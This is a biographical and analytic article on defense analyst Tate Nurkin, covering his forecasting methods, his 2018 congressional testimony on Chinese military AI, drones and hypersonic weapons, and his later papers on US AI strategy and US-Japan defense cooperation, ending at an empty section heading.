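# Tate Nurkin on military AI, autonomy and China's defense technology

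## Nurkin's career and how he studies future weapons

Tate Nurkin is an American defense analyst. He writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) and uncrewed systems change warfare, about China's weapons programs, and about what the United States and its allies should do in response. An uncrewed system is an air, land, surface or underwater vehicle with no one aboard that either steers itself or is controlled remotely by a pilot. Nurkin ran futures research at Jane's, a British company known for its reference works on ships, aircraft and weapons. Since 2018 he has had his own consulting and research firm, OTH Intelligence Group.

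Policymakers encounter Nurkin's work mostly through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to examine how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, and the Commission sends Congress a yearly report recommending laws and government action. Nurkin has testified before it at least twice. At its *Hearing on China's Military Reforms* in February 2018, he appeared alongside experts from the Naval War College, the RAND Corporation and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He was the lead author of *China's Advanced Weapons Systems* (2018), written for the Commission, and OTH wrote another study for it, on China's remote sensing, in December 2024. These invitations and contracts are good evidence that officials want to hear his views, but because the Commission only advises Congress, they are weaker evidence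 that officials act on them.

### From wargames to weapons forecasting

Nurkin has degrees in history and political science from Duke University and in international affairs from Georgia Tech. Early in his career, he worked on the wargaming and simulation team of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and at the Strategic Assessment Center of SAIC, a large defense contractor, mainly supporting US defense and intelligence agencies. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, in its profile *Tate Nurkin*, credits him with nearly 25 years of designing wargames and scenario exercises.

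He joined Jane's around 2006 and for a time managed its consulting practice for defense, risk and security. In 2013 he became the founding executive director of its Strategic Assessments and Futures Studies Center, which analyzed geopolitical competition, future military capabilities and the arms industry. The center did some of this work for individual clients.

From 2014 to 2018 he also served on two World Economic Forum councils, first on nuclear security and then on international security. The second council studied what the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" would mean for defense. The Forum uses this term for AI, robotics, advanced manufacturing and related technologies developing together, and Nurkin adopted it in his own work. His long list of these technologies includes AI, cloud computing, blockchain, quantum computing, biomaterials and energy storage. Some were in daily commercial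 use by 2018 and others were still largely experimental, so a forecast about them as a group is hard to check.

Nurkin left Jane's and set up OTH in March 2018. Since January 2019 he has worked with armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency, to write the DEFTECH Scan, a public survey of new defense technology that appears every two months. The Scan contributes to a foresight program. According to armasuisse's *Research programme 7* (2023), the program is meant to spot disruptive technologies and imagine, through concrete cases, how they could affect Swiss security.

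Two Washington think tanks, the Atlantic Council and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, still list Nurkin as a nonresident senior fellow, an outside affiliate whose main job is elsewhere. Neither profile is recent. The Atlantic Council's describes a paper due in the fall of 2019 as forthcoming, and the newest publication on the center's dates from December 2020.

### Scenario planning, red teaming and wargaming

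The Atlantic Council lists scenario planning, red teaming and wargaming as Nurkin's specialties. All three are ways to think about wars that have not happened, and the drone swarm, a weapon he often writes about, can illustrate how they differ. A swarm is a group of uncrewed systems that communicate and divide a task among themselves. Some might carry sensors, others weapons or jammers, and a few might fly ahead as decoys to make enemy air defenses reveal their positions. A drone light show does not count as a swarm because each aircraft follows a preprogrammed path.

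Scenario planning starts from a decision with long consequences, such as how a navy should arm the ships it will sail in 2040. The planners list what could change the answer: budgets, alliances, the price of drones, progress in radar. They keep the few factors that are both important and uncertain, and combine different outcomes of these into a handful of contrasting worlds. In one, swarms are cheap and effective and the likely enemy is a major power. In another, jamming defeats most swarms and the navy mainly pursues smugglers. The planners consider how the proposed ship would perform in each world and note the early signs that each world is emerging. They may find that the design works well in only one future, or that some purchase makes sense in all of them. The method doesn't show how probable any of the futures is, and it can't account for a development that none of the planners thought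 of.

In red teaming, some of the participants try to defeat a plan made by their own side. They list the plan's assumptions, examine it with the adversary's aims, money and equipment in mind, and look for the cheapest way to make it fail. The planners then repair the plan or drop it. A red team examining a fleet's air defenses would soon consider cost. Nurkin (2018), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, quoted a magazine's calculation that a few $45,000 missiles are a cheap way to shoot down an $18 million Reaper drone, but an expensive way to shoot down one small commercial drone when 102 others are still flying the same mission. A red team can find a weakness like this without knowing whether the real adversary has noticed it or has the forces to exploit it. Americans playing Chinese officers may also reproduce what Americans already believe about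 Chinese officers.

A wargame adds an opponent who responds to each move. The designers choose a question, a starting situation, and the forces and aims of each side. The players choose their moves, and umpires decide the results using rules, dice, a computer model or their own judgment. The players then choose their next moves based on the new situation. After the last turn, everyone discusses why the players acted as they did, and sponsors often learn more from that discussion than from the final score.

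The techniques overlap in practice. A scenario can supply the opening situation of a wargame, and a red team can play the enemy. Nurkin made this point in February 2021 on *How to run a wargame* (2021), a podcast episode from his former employer, Janes. In remarks quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Nurkin discusses wargaming on Janes World of Intelligence podcast* (2021), he called wargames a broad and often misunderstood tool with "real intersections with scenario planning", and stressed that they bring analysts together with people who have a stake in the decision.

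A British military wargamer interviewed in Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *Wargaming wisdom* (2024) is stricter about when to use wargames. He thinks a bit of planning, common sense and red teaming is enough for some problems. He treats a wargame as a model, and prefers a simple one to an elaborate AI-driven simulation that recreates all the problems of the real world and teaches its users nothing.

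Wargaming is hardest to do well for new weapons. In a podcast series on the subject, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab recommends games for exploring technologies whose effects have not yet appeared in the real world, but admits that some games have left players with misleading or wrong conclusions. Large autonomous swarms, for example, have no long combat record, so an umpire has to assume how many drones get through, and a generous assumption will make swarms look decisive. Such a game can still teach a good deal about how commanders react to a swarm, but it is poor evidence of how well the swarm works.

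### "Wonders at the Threshold"

Nurkin explained how he thinks about future weapons in "Wonders at the Threshold", a short essay in armasuisse's *Defence Future Technologies* (2017). He began with a failed forecast. For much of the 1990s and early 2000s, the US defense community expected a "revolution in military affairs", in which sensors, networks and precision-guided weapons would give commanders perfect knowledge of the battlefield and let them strike from far away. Planners had in mind a war against a comparable power, but the United States ended up fighting insurgents who used homemade bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. By Nurkin's account, this is why the movement stalled in the mid-2000s. The sensors and guided weapons were real, but planners had misjudged the kind of war in which the United States would need them.

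Perhaps because of this history, Nurkin was careful about prediction in the essay. His center at Jane's was then tracking more than two dozen technologies that several militaries had identified as interesting, but he called the pace and course of the coming changes "highly uncertain." He described the choices he thought every military would face when buying weapons, rather than ranking the technologies or predicting when they would arrive.

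One choice is between specialized equipment and equipment that commanders can adapt. At an internal Jane's workshop on munitions in June 2017, analysts repeatedly stressed the need for specialized weapons, such as very large bombs for hardened targets. Nurkin contrasted this with the growing demand for drones with interchangeable payloads, missiles with modular warheads and helicopters that can switch from delivering supplies to combat or rescue.

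Militaries also have to decide how much to spend on protecting a vehicle. For two decades they had paid for stealth, defensive systems and hulls that contain fire and flooding. Nurkin expected better sensors to make some of that protection less effective, and named quantum radar as the main candidate. Militaries can instead buy weapons cheap enough to lose. He saw this approach already in China's and Iran's cruise missiles, which the two countries hoped would overwhelm missile defenses by sheer number. He thought swarms would take it much further, since a swarm can keep operating after losing some of its members.

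His last choice is whether a ship or aircraft should be able to fight alone or work mainly as part of a network. Here he pointed to a US test in October 2016, in which three F/A-18 fighters released 103 very small Perdix drones, and to the prospect of pilots directing groups of uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit.

This is a useful set of questions to ask about a new weapon, especially about what a military gives up by buying it. It is a weak forecast because Nurkin expected militaries to pursue both sides of each choice, so almost any later weapon would fit. The evidence is also uneven. For the trend toward multi-mission helicopters, he relied on what he called "a cursory review" of manufacturers' press releases and marketing material, which show what companies hope to sell and only indirectly what armed forces need.

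### The research behind the 2018 report

Nurkin's report for the Commission had a narrower focus than the essay. The Commission had asked for bids on a one-time, unclassified assessment drawn from open sources, The National Interest reported in *Congressional Request For Proposal Solicits Expert Report on Chinese Weapons*. It wanted the assessment to cover, among other areas, directed energy weapons, such as those that use radio-frequency energy against electronics, and warheads that can maneuver on their way to a target. Jane's produced the report with Nurkin as lead author, and the Commission released it on May 10, 2018, about two months after he had left the company. The report covers five categories of weapons, as well as military uses of AI.

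Two terms recur in his writing on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Anti-access/area denial (A2/AD) refers to weapons and sensors meant to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or restrict their actions inside it. The usual example is China's anti-ship ballistic missiles, which threaten American aircraft carriers from long range. Informatized warfare is the PLA's term for war fought through networks, sensors and fast communication. Fighting this way makes a military dependent on its satellites and data links, so an opponent can gain a great deal by attacking them.

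Nurkin's testimony of February 15, 2018 covers much of the same ground as the report, and its footnotes indicate where he found his technical information. He cited Jane's own specialists for one judgment about electronic warfare. They had sent him written primers on May 20, 2017 and discussed the subject with him by phone three days later. Of the testimony's 45 footnotes, 11 cite Jane's publications or staff. Jane's knows military equipment well, but Nurkin relied on it a good deal, and a mistake by its analysts could enter his argument without an independent check.

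Open sources on Chinese weapons are hard to rely on because secrecy can hide a program altogether, and state media and state-owned companies have reason to exaggerate the programs they show. In the testimony, Nurkin called a Chinese claim to have overtaken the United States in electric ship propulsion "apocryphal" and wrote that American officials' admissions of lost ground worried him more. Giving such admissions more weight is sensible, because people are usually reluctant to admit their own side's weaknesses. It works less well when the officials are also asking Congress for money, since they may gain from describing a rival as ahead.

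Nurkin's caution about Chinese announcements varied. In June 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation reported flying 119 small drones together. In the armasuisse essay that November, Nurkin wrote that the company "claimed" to have flown the swarm, which was "purportedly" the largest yet tested. Three months later, before the Commission, he presented the same flight as a successful world-record test that demonstrated China's growing competence. His source for the flight was a *Jane's Defence Weekly* article published the same month it took place.

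## 2018: China's advanced weapons and the move to AI-enabled warfare

The 119-drone flight was a small part of the case Nurkin made to the Commission in February 2018. He told the commissioners that the PLA was going through three changes at once. Its leaders were turning a force meant for defending land into one that could control the seas near China. They also wanted it to operate much farther away, and were sending forces more often to the Gulf and the Indian Ocean and had opened a first overseas base, in Djibouti. Finally, they were preparing for the stage after informatized warfare, which the PLA calls intelligentized warfare and in which AI supports decisions and runs weapons.

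Nurkin expected the move to AI to take about two decades and thought it might prove the most far-reaching of these changes, because investing in AI gave China "an opportunity to shift the nature of the competition itself." The United States had long dominated undersea warfare, for example, and a rival that tried to match its submarines would be competing on American terms. If battles came to depend mainly on software, much of what the United States had spent on its older strengths would count for less.

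How much AI-enabled warfare would reduce the value of an existing military lead is debatable. A swarm of small drones still needs something to carry it within range, sensors to find its targets and factories to replace its losses, so a country with good ships, aircraft and satellites keeps some of its lead. Nurkin acknowledged that the United States was also ahead in AI itself in 2018. He did not predict that China would overtake it in military AI, but said the prospect, over a decade or more, "should not be discounted or dismissed."

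### The evidence for Chinese military AI

Nurkin began with the plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2017 to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Its last phase, from 2025 to 2030, covers military and national security uses. Nurkin took the short schedule as a sign of confidence, since the stages of Made in China 2025, a broader industrial plan, run until 2049. He then listed China's advantages, including huge amounts of data, fierce competition among its technology companies, close ties to Silicon Valley and researchers returning from American firms and universities. China's market was also attractive enough that foreign companies would form joint ventures and share data to enter it.

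These are advantages for Chinese AI in general, and turning good commercial research into a weapon that officers will trust takes much more work. Nurkin made the same point when discussing the United States, telling the commissioners that a new technology becomes a military capability only when training, organization, operating concepts and purchasing rules change with it. He didn't examine how well the PLA was making any of those changes.

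Critics questioned the quality of Chinese research papers and the nature of the citations to them. Nurkin called these concerns legitimate but thought China's growing influence on the field was real. He quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who by then ran the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, on the rapid rise of Chinese authors in AI. The number of authors is reasonable evidence that China has a large research community, but poor evidence about its weapons.

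Nurkin had less evidence on weapons. One piece was a statement to *China Daily* in August 2016 by Wang Changqing of a state-owned missile manufacturer. Wang said that commanders would be able to steer China's future cruise missiles in real time, fire them and leave them to find the target, or give them more tasks in flight. Nurkin took the ability to add tasks to mean that a missile could assess the situation and change its target or route by itself. That interpretation is generous, because Wang was describing what commanders could do, and a commander can give a missile a new task over a data link without any AI.

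The public evidence for the PLA's AI capabilities in 2018 consisted of a government plan, a company's demonstration flight and a manufacturer's description of missiles it had yet to build. Nurkin said that the underlying technologies were still in development and testing. He also quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who warned that surprise would be "endemic" because Americans would not see many of their rivals' advances "until we fight them." Work meant this as a reason to hurry, but it is equally a reason to distrust any confident estimate of how good the PLA's AI is, including an alarming one. A cautious planner may still want to spend money preparing for the worst case, but the argument for doing so rests on the consequences of being unprepared, since Nurkin's list of Chinese advantages does little to show how likely that case is.

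Nurkin described AI for decision-making mostly as something the United States should build. Commanders would face too much information, arriving too fast and of uneven quality, and software could help them sort it and choose a response. His most developed example is cognitive electronic warfare. Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radars and radios. An aircraft usually compares the signals it receives with a stored library of known ones, so it may have no effective response to a radar that its side has never recorded. A cognitive system would analyze the unfamiliar signal during the mission and work out a countermeasure. The Jane's specialists Nurkin consulted expected this to give the United States a "decisive advantage" in electronic warfare, but he cited no trial in which such a system had done this.

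### How a swarm defeats air defenses

Nurkin described drone swarms more fully than any other form of intelligentized warfare. He expected them to be especially prominent on future battlefields and much larger than the swarm in the 2017 test, since swarm concepts at the time involved hundreds of drones.

An air defense crew has to detect an aircraft, track it, identify it, assign a weapon and check whether the shot worked. A swarm makes each step harder. Once decoys have exposed the defenders' positions, armed drones attack them or pass the locations to aircraft that launch missiles from a safe distance. Meanwhile, other drones jam the links between the defenders' radars and launchers. In the more advanced concepts Nurkin described, the surviving drones can reassign tasks among themselves or even change the mission in flight.

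The cost comparison he quoted makes the defenders' position look even worse. Three missiles at $45,000 each cost $135,000, less than 1 percent of the price of an $18 million Reaper. The figures come from a magazine article about the American Perdix test, which used 103 drones. Firing one missile at each of them would cost about $4.6 million. If each drone cost $2,000, a price assumed here only for illustration, the attacker would spend $206,000 and the defender more than 22 times as much, even if every missile hit.

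Running out of missiles is a more serious problem than the cost of the defense, since spending $4.6 million to save a warship worth a billion dollars or more is a bargain. The ship carries a fixed number of missiles and usually can't reload during a fight, so a second swarm could arrive when its launchers are empty. Nurkin therefore asked for defenses with a "deep magazine" as well as a low cost per shot. He had in mind lasers and other directed energy weapons, which fire for as long as they have power, and guns with cheap projectiles.

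The 2017 flight by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation is weak support for the full concept. Nurkin mentioned no jamming, no defenders and no target to find. One of the company's engineers told state media that swarms would "change the rules of the game", but the engineer had an interest in saying so because the company had just built one. Nurkin also named power as a limit, and it applies to China's drones as much as to American ones. A small drone needs more energy to carry a better sensor or a heavier payload, and bigger batteries add weight and cost. It is therefore hard to make a drone that is both long-range and cheap, and the cost argument depends on the low price.

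Nurkin also described uncrewed aircraft as a diplomatic tool. China had sold armed or armable drones such as the Wing Loong I and CH-4 to countries including Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Egypt, Pakistan and Nigeria, and Indonesia was planning to buy some. He thought China cared less about the revenue than about closer relations with states that have oil and gas or could counterbalance India. He gave no example of a buyer changing its policy afterward.

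### Satellites and electronic warfare

Jane's report covered counter-space weapons, uncrewed systems, maneuverable reentry vehicles, directed energy weapons and electromagnetic railguns, with military AI as a separate subject. According to the press release of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Jane's judged counter-space weapons to be China's highest near-term priority but expected autonomous uncrewed systems and AI to become the highest priority in the long run. In his testimony, Nurkin described a path by which China could reach "the commanding heights of cognitive warfare" ahead of the United States by the start of the 2030s.

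Counter-space weapons came first because they exploit American dependence on satellites. Nurkin described four kinds of Chinese capability: ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, spacecraft that approach a satellite in orbit, directed energy weapons, and hacking that can disable a satellite for several minutes or longer. He called the denial of American satellites "the ultimate game-changer." He also quoted an Air Force general, Nina Armagno, who warned that by 2025 Russia and China would be able to threaten every US satellite in any orbit. Outsiders can hardly check this prediction, because a country can hold a satellite at risk without touching it.

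The same logic applied to radars and radios on Earth. Nurkin thought that the United States had operated largely unchallenged in the electromagnetic spectrum for most of the previous 15 years, and he quoted a Pentagon official, William Conley, on "twenty-five years of inattention" to electronic warfare. China, by contrast, had set up the Strategic Support Force in late 2015 to bring electronic, cyber and space operations under one command. Its planners wanted to combine hacking, jamming and physical strikes to create blind spots in an enemy's view of the battle. Nurkin relied mostly on press reports for his account of the new force, and one report's headline called it an enigma. He treated the merger as an important Chinese advantage, but China dissolved the force in April 2024 and divided its missions among new organizations for space, cyberspace and information support.

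### Hypersonic glide vehicles: a forecast that was too slow

Missiles provide the clearest test of Nurkin's forecasting. Defenders can calculate the arc of a traditional ballistic warhead and aim an interceptor at a point ahead of it. A maneuverable reentry vehicle is a warhead that changes course on the way down, which makes that calculation unreliable and lets the warhead follow a moving ship. China had already deployed two anti-ship missiles, the DF-21D and DF-26, that analysts thought carried such warheads. Nurkin noted that the missiles were still vulnerable because China has to find and track an aircraft carrier before hitting it, and the United States could attack the sensors and links used to do this.

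A rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle up and releases it, and the vehicle then glides toward its target at more than five times the speed of sound, steering as it goes. China had tested its glide vehicle seven times, six of them successfully. Engineers were still working on how to maneuver it and communicate with it at such speeds, and Nurkin said it might not enter service until the late 2020s.

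China was much faster than that. It paraded the DF-17, a missile that carries a glide vehicle, in October 2019, and the Pentagon's 2021 report on the Chinese military dates the start of its fielding to 2020, about two years after the testimony. Nurkin had hedged with "perhaps", and his forecast matched the US defense community's expectation of deployment by the end of the 2020s, but the forecast was still wrong by most of a decade. Threat analysts are often accused of exaggerating, but here Nurkin underestimated China's speed. Fielding the missile does not prove that China has solved every problem on Nurkin's list, and the DF-17's range and accuracy remain untested in war.

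Nurkin also argued that glide vehicles would make the region less stable. If leaders believe that nobody can stop these weapons, they have a reason to strike first in a crisis, before they lose their own forces. But in the same testimony he explained China's program as a response to American missile defenses, which China feared were weakening its ability to deter an attack. If so, glide vehicles could also make a crisis less dangerous, because a country that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to strike early. Which effect is stronger depends on what the missiles can reach, a question Nurkin did not work through. They are most destabilizing when they threaten the other side's missiles, airfields and command posts.

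### Uncrewed systems at sea

China's uncrewed boats, submarines and ground vehicles lagged behind its drones in 2018. Of the three, Nurkin saw the most progress in boats. At an exhibition in Qingdao in 2017, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation had shown four designs for jobs ranging from surveying the seabed to hunting submarines. A company spokesman expected leading navies to operate crewed and uncrewed vessels together within a decade.

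Nurkin thought the undersea versions would help China with one of its main military weaknesses. Cheap underwater drones could watch more water than a small number of submarines, and work alongside a network of seabed sensors that a Chinese shipbuilder was developing to keep American submarines away from the coast. The US Navy was also heading for a shortage of attack submarines. He expected these trends to start challenging American control undersea around the mid-2020s.

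The forecast has held up fairly well. In March 2026 Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, an intelligence director in the US Navy, testified to the same Commission that the PLA was trying to dominate undersea warfare and could become a credible threat to the American submarine advantage in the coming years. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Brookes and other senior officers saw new Chinese submarines and drone weapons as part of this threat. The officials were describing roughly the contest Nurkin had predicted, at about the predicted time, but they still said only that the advantage might be lost later. Their warning is better evidence about hardware than about AI. Analysts can photograph and count submarines and drones, but they can tell very little from a photograph about how well an underwater drone can navigate or choose a target without help.

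### The "small window" and Nurkin's advice

Jane's concluded that the United States kept an overall advantage but had a "small window" of at most a decade to develop new weapons and concepts to counter China's programs. The Washington Free Beacon quoted the report's prediction that these weapons would probably be part of the strategic landscape "in a decade. Or less." The newspaper attributed the report to the Commission, whose press release carries a disclaimer that publication does not imply endorsement.

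The decade ends in May 2028 if counted from May 2018, so it is too early for a final verdict. A single deadline also doesn't suit these technologies, because their timelines differ. The anti-ship missiles were in service before Jane's finished the report, and the glide vehicles arrived two years after it. The AI-directed swarms that worried Nurkin most were a project for the 2030s.

Nurkin advised the United States to concentrate on the undersea domain, missile defense, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. He named eight kinds of equipment to invest in. Some, such as small replacement satellites, reusable rockets to launch them and navigation that works without GPS, would help American forces keep fighting after losing satellites. Others would match what China was building, including glide vehicles and uncrewed air and sea systems. He added five supporting fields: AI, energy storage, information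 security, advanced materials and new manufacturing methods. The list is long for testimony that stressed the need to prioritize, and he gave no costs and didn't say what to cut first if money ran short.

The electromagnetic railgun shows why an order of priority would have helped. A railgun fires a projectile at very high speed using electric current instead of explosive propellant. Nurkin wanted it, or a similar gun, as a cheap way to shoot down missiles. He acknowledged that it needs about 25 megawatts, enough for almost 19,000 homes, and that, according to a magazine article he quoted, only the Zumwalt-class destroyers could generate that much. The Navy built three of those ships. In 2021 it paused its railgun program to free money for other priorities, including directed energy, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare, all of which were also on Nurkin's list. He had correctly identified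 power as one of the main obstacles but still recommended the gun, alongside alternatives.

Nurkin's remaining advice was about how the United States develops and protects technology. He argued that it was time to reconsider the old view that China could only copy, but he also considered acquiring foreign technology central to its recent success. Much of this acquisition was legal. China's science ministry reported research relationships with 158 countries and regions. The corporation that flew the 119 drones had agreed to spend $20 million over five years on a joint research center with the University of Technology Sydney, to work on subjects including AI, quantum computing and robotics. Nurkin's evidence about which technologies China sought was weaker, because he used a US security agency's figures for East Asia and the Pacific as a whole and assumed that they represented China.

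Nurkin proposed that the government bring companies from different industries together to agree on which technologies most need protection and to write common guidelines for protecting them. He wanted American allies in Asia to do the same, since a restriction in one country achieves little if a laboratory in another will share the work. He also urged the Pentagon to make more use of "other transaction" agreements, which let it pay for prototypes faster by avoiding many of the usual contracting rules. Those rules exist partly to protect competition and public money, but Nurkin was willing to give up some of that protection for speed. He thought the US military had fallen behind in hypersonics and electronic warfare largely through inattention, and had begun to hurry only once China's and Russia's progress was obvious.

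## 2019 to 2020: AI strategy, cooperation with Japan and the five revolutions

Nurkin's 2018 advice to the Commission mostly listed weapons and research fields for the United States to fund. Over the next two years he wrote more about the technology companies, universities, allied governments and Pentagon buyers that would develop them. The Atlantic Council published three long papers from this work between December 2019 and November 2020.

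### A national security strategy for AI

*A Candle in the Dark* (Nurkin and Rodriguez, 2019), published on December 10, 2019, proposed a US national security strategy for AI. Nurkin was the lead author. His co-author, Stephen Rodriguez, was the founding partner of One Defense, a company that looks for commercial technology the defense industry could use. He therefore had a business interest in the paper's recommendation of closer ties between the commercial technology and defense industries.

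Sixteen countries had published national AI strategies, but the United States had not. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, but it gave agencies no new money and set no priorities among uses of AI. Nurkin and Rodriguez argued that a fuller strategy should help American companies and researchers produce safe and trustworthy AI, strengthen the United States and its allies in their competition with China, and steer the use of AI around the world toward privacy, individual liberty and the rule of law. They grouped their recommendations under five verbs: direct, engage, govern, compete and protect.

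"Direct" meant choosing investments by the military result the government wanted. The priorities included countering deepfakes and cyberattacks, sorting intelligence, cognitive electronic warfare, training, maintenance and autonomous vehicles. Nurkin and Rodriguez also wanted a survey of American research every two years and a task force to collect and clean the government's scattered data. They worried about a "data gap", citing a forecast that China's share of the world's data would rise from 17 percent in 2010 to 28 percent in 2025 while the American share fell from 27 to 18 percent. These totals are a poor measure of military potential, and they conceded that financial data would not necessarily improve a drone swarm. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council (2026), introducing a report by its AI commission, still wrote of the United States "maintaining the lead" in AI capability, so a smaller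 share of the data does not seem to have been decisive.

Under "engage", Nurkin and Rodriguez tried to explain why technology companies avoided the Pentagon. Thousands of Google engineers had pressed their company to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to help the military identify possible targets. Nurkin and Rodriguez thought that slow purchasing and disputes over intellectual property put off more companies than ethics did. They advised the government to buy faster and to point out that much defense work, such as logistics or detecting deepfakes, does not involve firing weapons. They also wanted officials to tell companies that the Americans were "the good guys," which is unlikely to persuade an engineer who objects to a particular use of a program. Their better argument was that American courts, legislators and voters can stop a bad use of AI, as San Francisco did when it barred its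 city agencies from using facial recognition.

For "govern", they recommended more money for AI safety research, national standards for ethical AI and ways of holding developers accountable. They hoped the standards would become the basis for international rules modeled on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which they credited with preventing the weaponization of space for over fifty years. The treaty is a weaker precedent than they suggested. It bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but permits conventional anti-satellite missiles like those Nurkin had described to the Commission in 2018.

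The recommendations on competition and protection relied heavily on allies. Nurkin and Rodriguez proposed a standing technology alliance of democracies, more wargames about competition with China, and stronger protection for patents and source code. They accepted that the government couldn't match private salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for AI specialists, and suggested recruiting people for specific missions instead. They also wanted to share more data with Europe, whose privacy law makes this difficult. They told Congress to "adapt" that law rather than adopt it, but didn't say which of its protections to keep.

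The Trump administration issued an AI Action Plan in July 2025. That November, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) published *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, which draws lessons from six types of national strategy. Anca Agachi had also helped to produce the 2019 paper.

### Joint projects with Japan

In April 2020, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of US-Japan Defense Collaboration* (Nurkin and Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2020) recommended a range of joint projects, mainly on uncrewed systems, AI and hypersonic missiles. Nurkin's co-author, Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi, was a visiting professor at Pusan National University in South Korea and had served in the reserves of Japan's army. The Atlantic Council produced the report in partnership with the Japanese embassy, which had a stake in the subject.

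Japan has a shrinking population and has to watch remote islands, including the Senkakus, which China also claims. About 150,000 of its roughly 250,000 active military personnel were in the army, although the authors considered air and naval forces more essential. Drones can patrol for longer than human crews, and machine learning can help a small staff review the recordings. Cooperation would give the United States a stronger ally close to China and access to Japanese robotics, batteries and advanced materials. Drones and AI also have many uses that don't involve weapons, which makes joint work easier to defend in a country whose constitution restricts military action.

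Nurkin and Hinata-Yamaguchi proposed that the United States and Japan develop a long-range anti-ship missile launched from land, and that Washington encourage Japan to work with Lockheed Martin on a successor to its F-2 fighter. They suggested joint work on swarms and on loyal wingmen, relatively cheap autonomous aircraft that fly with a crewed one and take tasks from its pilot. A Japanese illustration showed three drones flying with the new fighter, one carrying sensors, one firing a missile and one drawing enemy fire. They also proposed work on uncrewed vessels for hunting submarines, training simulators that use AI, and weapons against drones. Japan had already tested a microwave weapon on seven commercial drones. Nurkin and Hinata-Yamaguchi thought a joint hypersonic missile would be politically difficult and a joint defense against such missiles more realistic.

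They wanted many smaller and shorter projects alongside the big ones because they saw several obstacles to cooperation. China was Japan's largest trading partner as well as its main military worry, and Japan limited its defense budget to about 1 percent of GDP. American companies feared losing technology and revenue, and both sides still resented how their earlier work on the F-2 had gone. American officials tended to begin with what a weapon had to do in combat, while Japanese officials cared more about developing technology and supporting their own industry. Even the SM-3 Block IIA, a missile interceptor the two countries had successfully developed, had suffered from poor communication and uncertain funding.

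The fighter proposal failed. Japan's defense procurement agency had rejected a Lockheed Martin design about two weeks before the report came out, though the authors still thought American participation was possible. Japan is now developing the aircraft with Britain and Italy, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *ADM Eyes on Asia* (2025), and Nordot reported in 2024 that the United States was not part of the project.

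Cooperation on drones has gone better. In December 2023 the two governments agreed to joint research on AI for drones that would fly with Japan's new fighter, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Japan MoD, US DoD sign joint agreement for AI, UAS research*. The U.S. Air Force's *US, Japan formalize SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety* reported that in September 2025 they added SAMURAI, a project on software that lets a drone monitor its own AI and keep flying safely. Japan has also flown five test drones together, and The Aviationist's *Japan Tests Subaru’s Drones in MUM-T and Autonomous Flight Trials* (2025) listed joint research with the United States among Japan's current work. All of this work is still research. Kadidal reported in *Japan, Australia to co-operate on MQ-28A to advance JASDF manned-unmanned teaming* that Japan has turned to Australia's MQ-28A for experience with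 a more mature aircraft. In 2020 Nurkin and Hinata-Yamaguchi had cited the same aircraft as evidence that the United States would work with close allies on this technology.

The largest joint project is the Glide Phase Interceptor, a missile meant to destroy hypersonic glide vehicles before they begin their final dive. The United States and Japan signed the agreement in May 2024, when the United States planned to first deploy the missile in the mid-2030s, according to Defense News' *US and Japan sign agreement to co-develop hypersonic interceptor* (2024). In April 2026 Northrop Grumman, the American contractor, said the work was divided equally. American companies supply the first-stage booster and the seeker that finds the target, and Japan supplies the second-stage motor and many of the parts that steer the missile. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is due to deliver the Japanese parts in March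 2029, Naval News' *U.S.-Japan GPI Workshare Revealed* reported.

Funding has again been a problem. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Boosts Funds for Hypersonic Interceptor to $1.3 Billion* (2026), cuts in 2025 delayed the interceptor by roughly three years before the Pentagon added $475 million to speed it up. Northrop Grumman now expects a preliminary design review by 2028, according to EDR Magazine's *Northrop Grumman awarded Glide Phase Interceptor development modification contract* (2026). This review is an early check on whether the design can meet its requirements. Nurkin and Hinata-Yamaguchi were right that missile defense was a promising area, but the two countries had worked together on it since 1998 and might well have built the interceptor without their advice.

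### The five revolutions

Nurkin had told the Commission in 2018 that a new technology is not yet a military capability. The Japan report added science before technology and effect after capability. If the technology is a program that recognizes ships in photographs, the science is the machine learning research behind it, and the effect is that fewer hostile ships pass unnoticed.

In November 2020 Nurkin built a broader framework on this idea. *The Five Revolutions* (Nurkin, 2020) listed 19 technologies that interested militaries across the Indo-Pacific, from AI and blockchain to hypersonic flight. He found such lists vague. "AI" covers many techniques, and a drone can scout, jam or attack, so an analyst who knows that a country invests in either still knows little about what it wants to do. He thought militaries were more consistent in the results they wanted, and sorted their efforts into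 five areas in which they sought "step-changes", or revolutions. An early version, which he developed at Jane's in 2016, had four areas, and he later added cyber and information operations.

| Area | What militaries want | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, processing and cognition | To collect more information, understand it faster and decide sooner | Ocean of Things, a US project to scatter thousands of floating sensors that monitor ships, submarines and aircraft |
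| Human and machine performance | People and vehicles that are stronger, better protected and better at working together | A 2020 Australian air force exercise that linked separate simulators for virtual training |
| Manufacturing, supply chains and logistics | Faster and cheaper design, production and repair | A prototype US fighter that engineers designed, built and flew within a year |
| Communication, navigation, targeting and strike | To connect scattered forces, navigate without satellites and hit distant targets | India's SMART, a missile that carries a torpedo beyond its normal range |
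| Cyber and information operations | To attack or defend networks, and to spread or detect false information | AI-generated pictures and profiles in influence campaigns |

Manufacturing fits the scheme least well, because building a fighter in a year is a way to get many different military effects rather than an effect itself.

### An AI pilot in the framework

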